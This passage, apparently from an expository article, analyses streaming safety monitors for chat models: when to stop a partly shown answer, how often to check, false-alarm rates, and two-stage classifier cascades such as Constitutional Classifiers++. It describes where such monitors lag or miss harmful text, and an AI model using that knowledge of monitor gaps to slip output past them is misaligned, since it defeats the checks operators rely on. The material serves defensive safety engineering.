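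As long as nobody sees the text, waiting never raises the expected loss. The expected loss from stopping, (1 − q) × c, stays the same on average as the model writes, while the system gains information. The system could even wait for the whole answer, and with a perfect judge to read it, would make no mistakes. Waiting does add delay and waste computation, but the main reason to stop earlier is that most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it.

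For a streamed answer, the immediate danger is that harmful text appears before the next check. Call the probability of this d, and suppose the next check will settle how the answer ends. Waiting then costs d × H, so it beats stopping when

d < (1 − q) × c / H

In the invented nine-sentence answer, q is 0.48 after sentence 2. With H = 99c, waiting is better if the chance of harm in the next sentence is below about 0.5%, even though q is far above 0.01. After sentence 6, where q is 0.96, that limit drops to 0.04%. A monitor for streamed text must therefore forecast both how the answer will end and how soon harm would begin.

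Stopping cannot undo harm that the user has already seen, so the threshold depends on how much harm a stop would still prevent. If a stop would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold for a one-time decision rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. Once a harmful passage is on the screen, q may be 1 whatever the system does, but stopping can still be worthwhile if more harmful detail would follow.

### How often to check a streamed answer

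Operators can hold text back until a filter has checked it, or show it at once and check it afterwards. Microsoft offers approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service the second option. The text appears faster, but Microsoft warns that the filter's signal arrives late, so users may see harmful passages before they are flagged. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that end a reply partway through, with "refusal" as the stated reason for stopping. The developer must then reset the conversation, for example by removing or rephrasing the turn. The prefilling results make this a sensible precaution, because a half-written harmful answer left in the context could make the next reply more likely to continue it.

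If a system shows text immediately and checks it every k tokens, users will see an average of about k/2 harmful tokens before a perfect check stops the output. That is roughly 12 tokens when checks are 25 tokens apart and 50 when they are 100 apart. Holding back k tokens until they are checked avoids this but delays the answer. At 50 tokens per second, a 25-token buffer adds half a second and a 100-token buffer adds two seconds.

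Recent systems differ in how much text they check at a time. *SentGuard* checks each complete sentence while the model writes the next ones, and releases only the sentences that pass. It argues that checks on single tokens are unstable and produce many false alarms, especially in long reasoning. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every token before releasing it, using a detector with only 16 million trainable parameters. *FreoStream* argues that filters block harmless answers on sensitive subjects and let some attacks through because they can't see the text that comes next.

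Checking more often also makes a false alarm more likely in each answer. If each check wrongly flags a safe answer with probability 0.001, independently of the others, then 20 checks stop 2% of safe answers and 500 checks stop 39%. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so the real increase would be smaller.

Stopping a response before any harm is visible can be correct. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 unsafe responses and compared these positions with where three filters stepped in. Two filters trained on token labels, including a version of Qwen3Guard, tended to act before the marked token, which the paper calls premature. But all 300 responses did turn harmful, so every early stop in this test prevented harm. The comparison doesn't measure how often the two filters also stop safe answers that begin in a similar way, so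 it can't show whether they act too early.

### False alarms when harm is rare

With exact values of q, the number of checks would hardly matter. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proves a limit on how many safe answers ever trigger an alarm, however often the system looks. For a prompt that starts at q(0) and an alarm threshold θ, the share is at most

[(1 − θ) / θ] × [q(0) / (1 − q(0))]

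In the two-branch example with θ = 0.90, the limit is 0.0022, and the actual share of safe answers that reach 0.90 is 0.0020. The limit is useless when θ is below q(0), because it then exceeds one. It also fails when q is estimated, so the paper sets the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. In its experiments, the share of safe answers that the filter altered stayed close to the chosen target.

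Suppose an imperfect detector catches 95% of harmful answers and flags 0.1% of safe ones. In a million answers, it would raise these alarms:

| Harmful answers per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Whether to act on an alarm still depends on c and H. At H = 99c, stopping is worthwhile when more than 1% of alarms are correct. If 100 answers per million are harmful, the system should therefore stop every flagged answer, even though more than nine in ten of these stops are wrongful. If only 10 per million are harmful, too few alarms are correct to justify stopping. A detector that returns a calibrated q needs no separate adjustment for how rare harm is, because q already reflects that rarity for the given prompt.

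A second check can remove most false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude models in which a simple probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so the larger classifier cleared about 99% of what it received. Some of those refusals were justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals was below 0.05%.

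The two-stage design had a relative compute overhead of 3.5%, compared with 150% for a single classifier that read all exchanges and refused 0.038% of them. The first version of the system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation. That increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 additional refusals.

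The threshold for a second check can be far lower than the threshold for stopping, because a needless check does so little harm. If it does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful stop, and the check always gives the right answer, checking is worthwhile at H = 99c once q exceeds about 0.0001. *PGuard* (2026) supports the same arrangement for models that handle images as well as text. It scores every token and can send flagged content to a slower reasoning model. Each application decides whether to report the content, interrupt the answer or redirect it.
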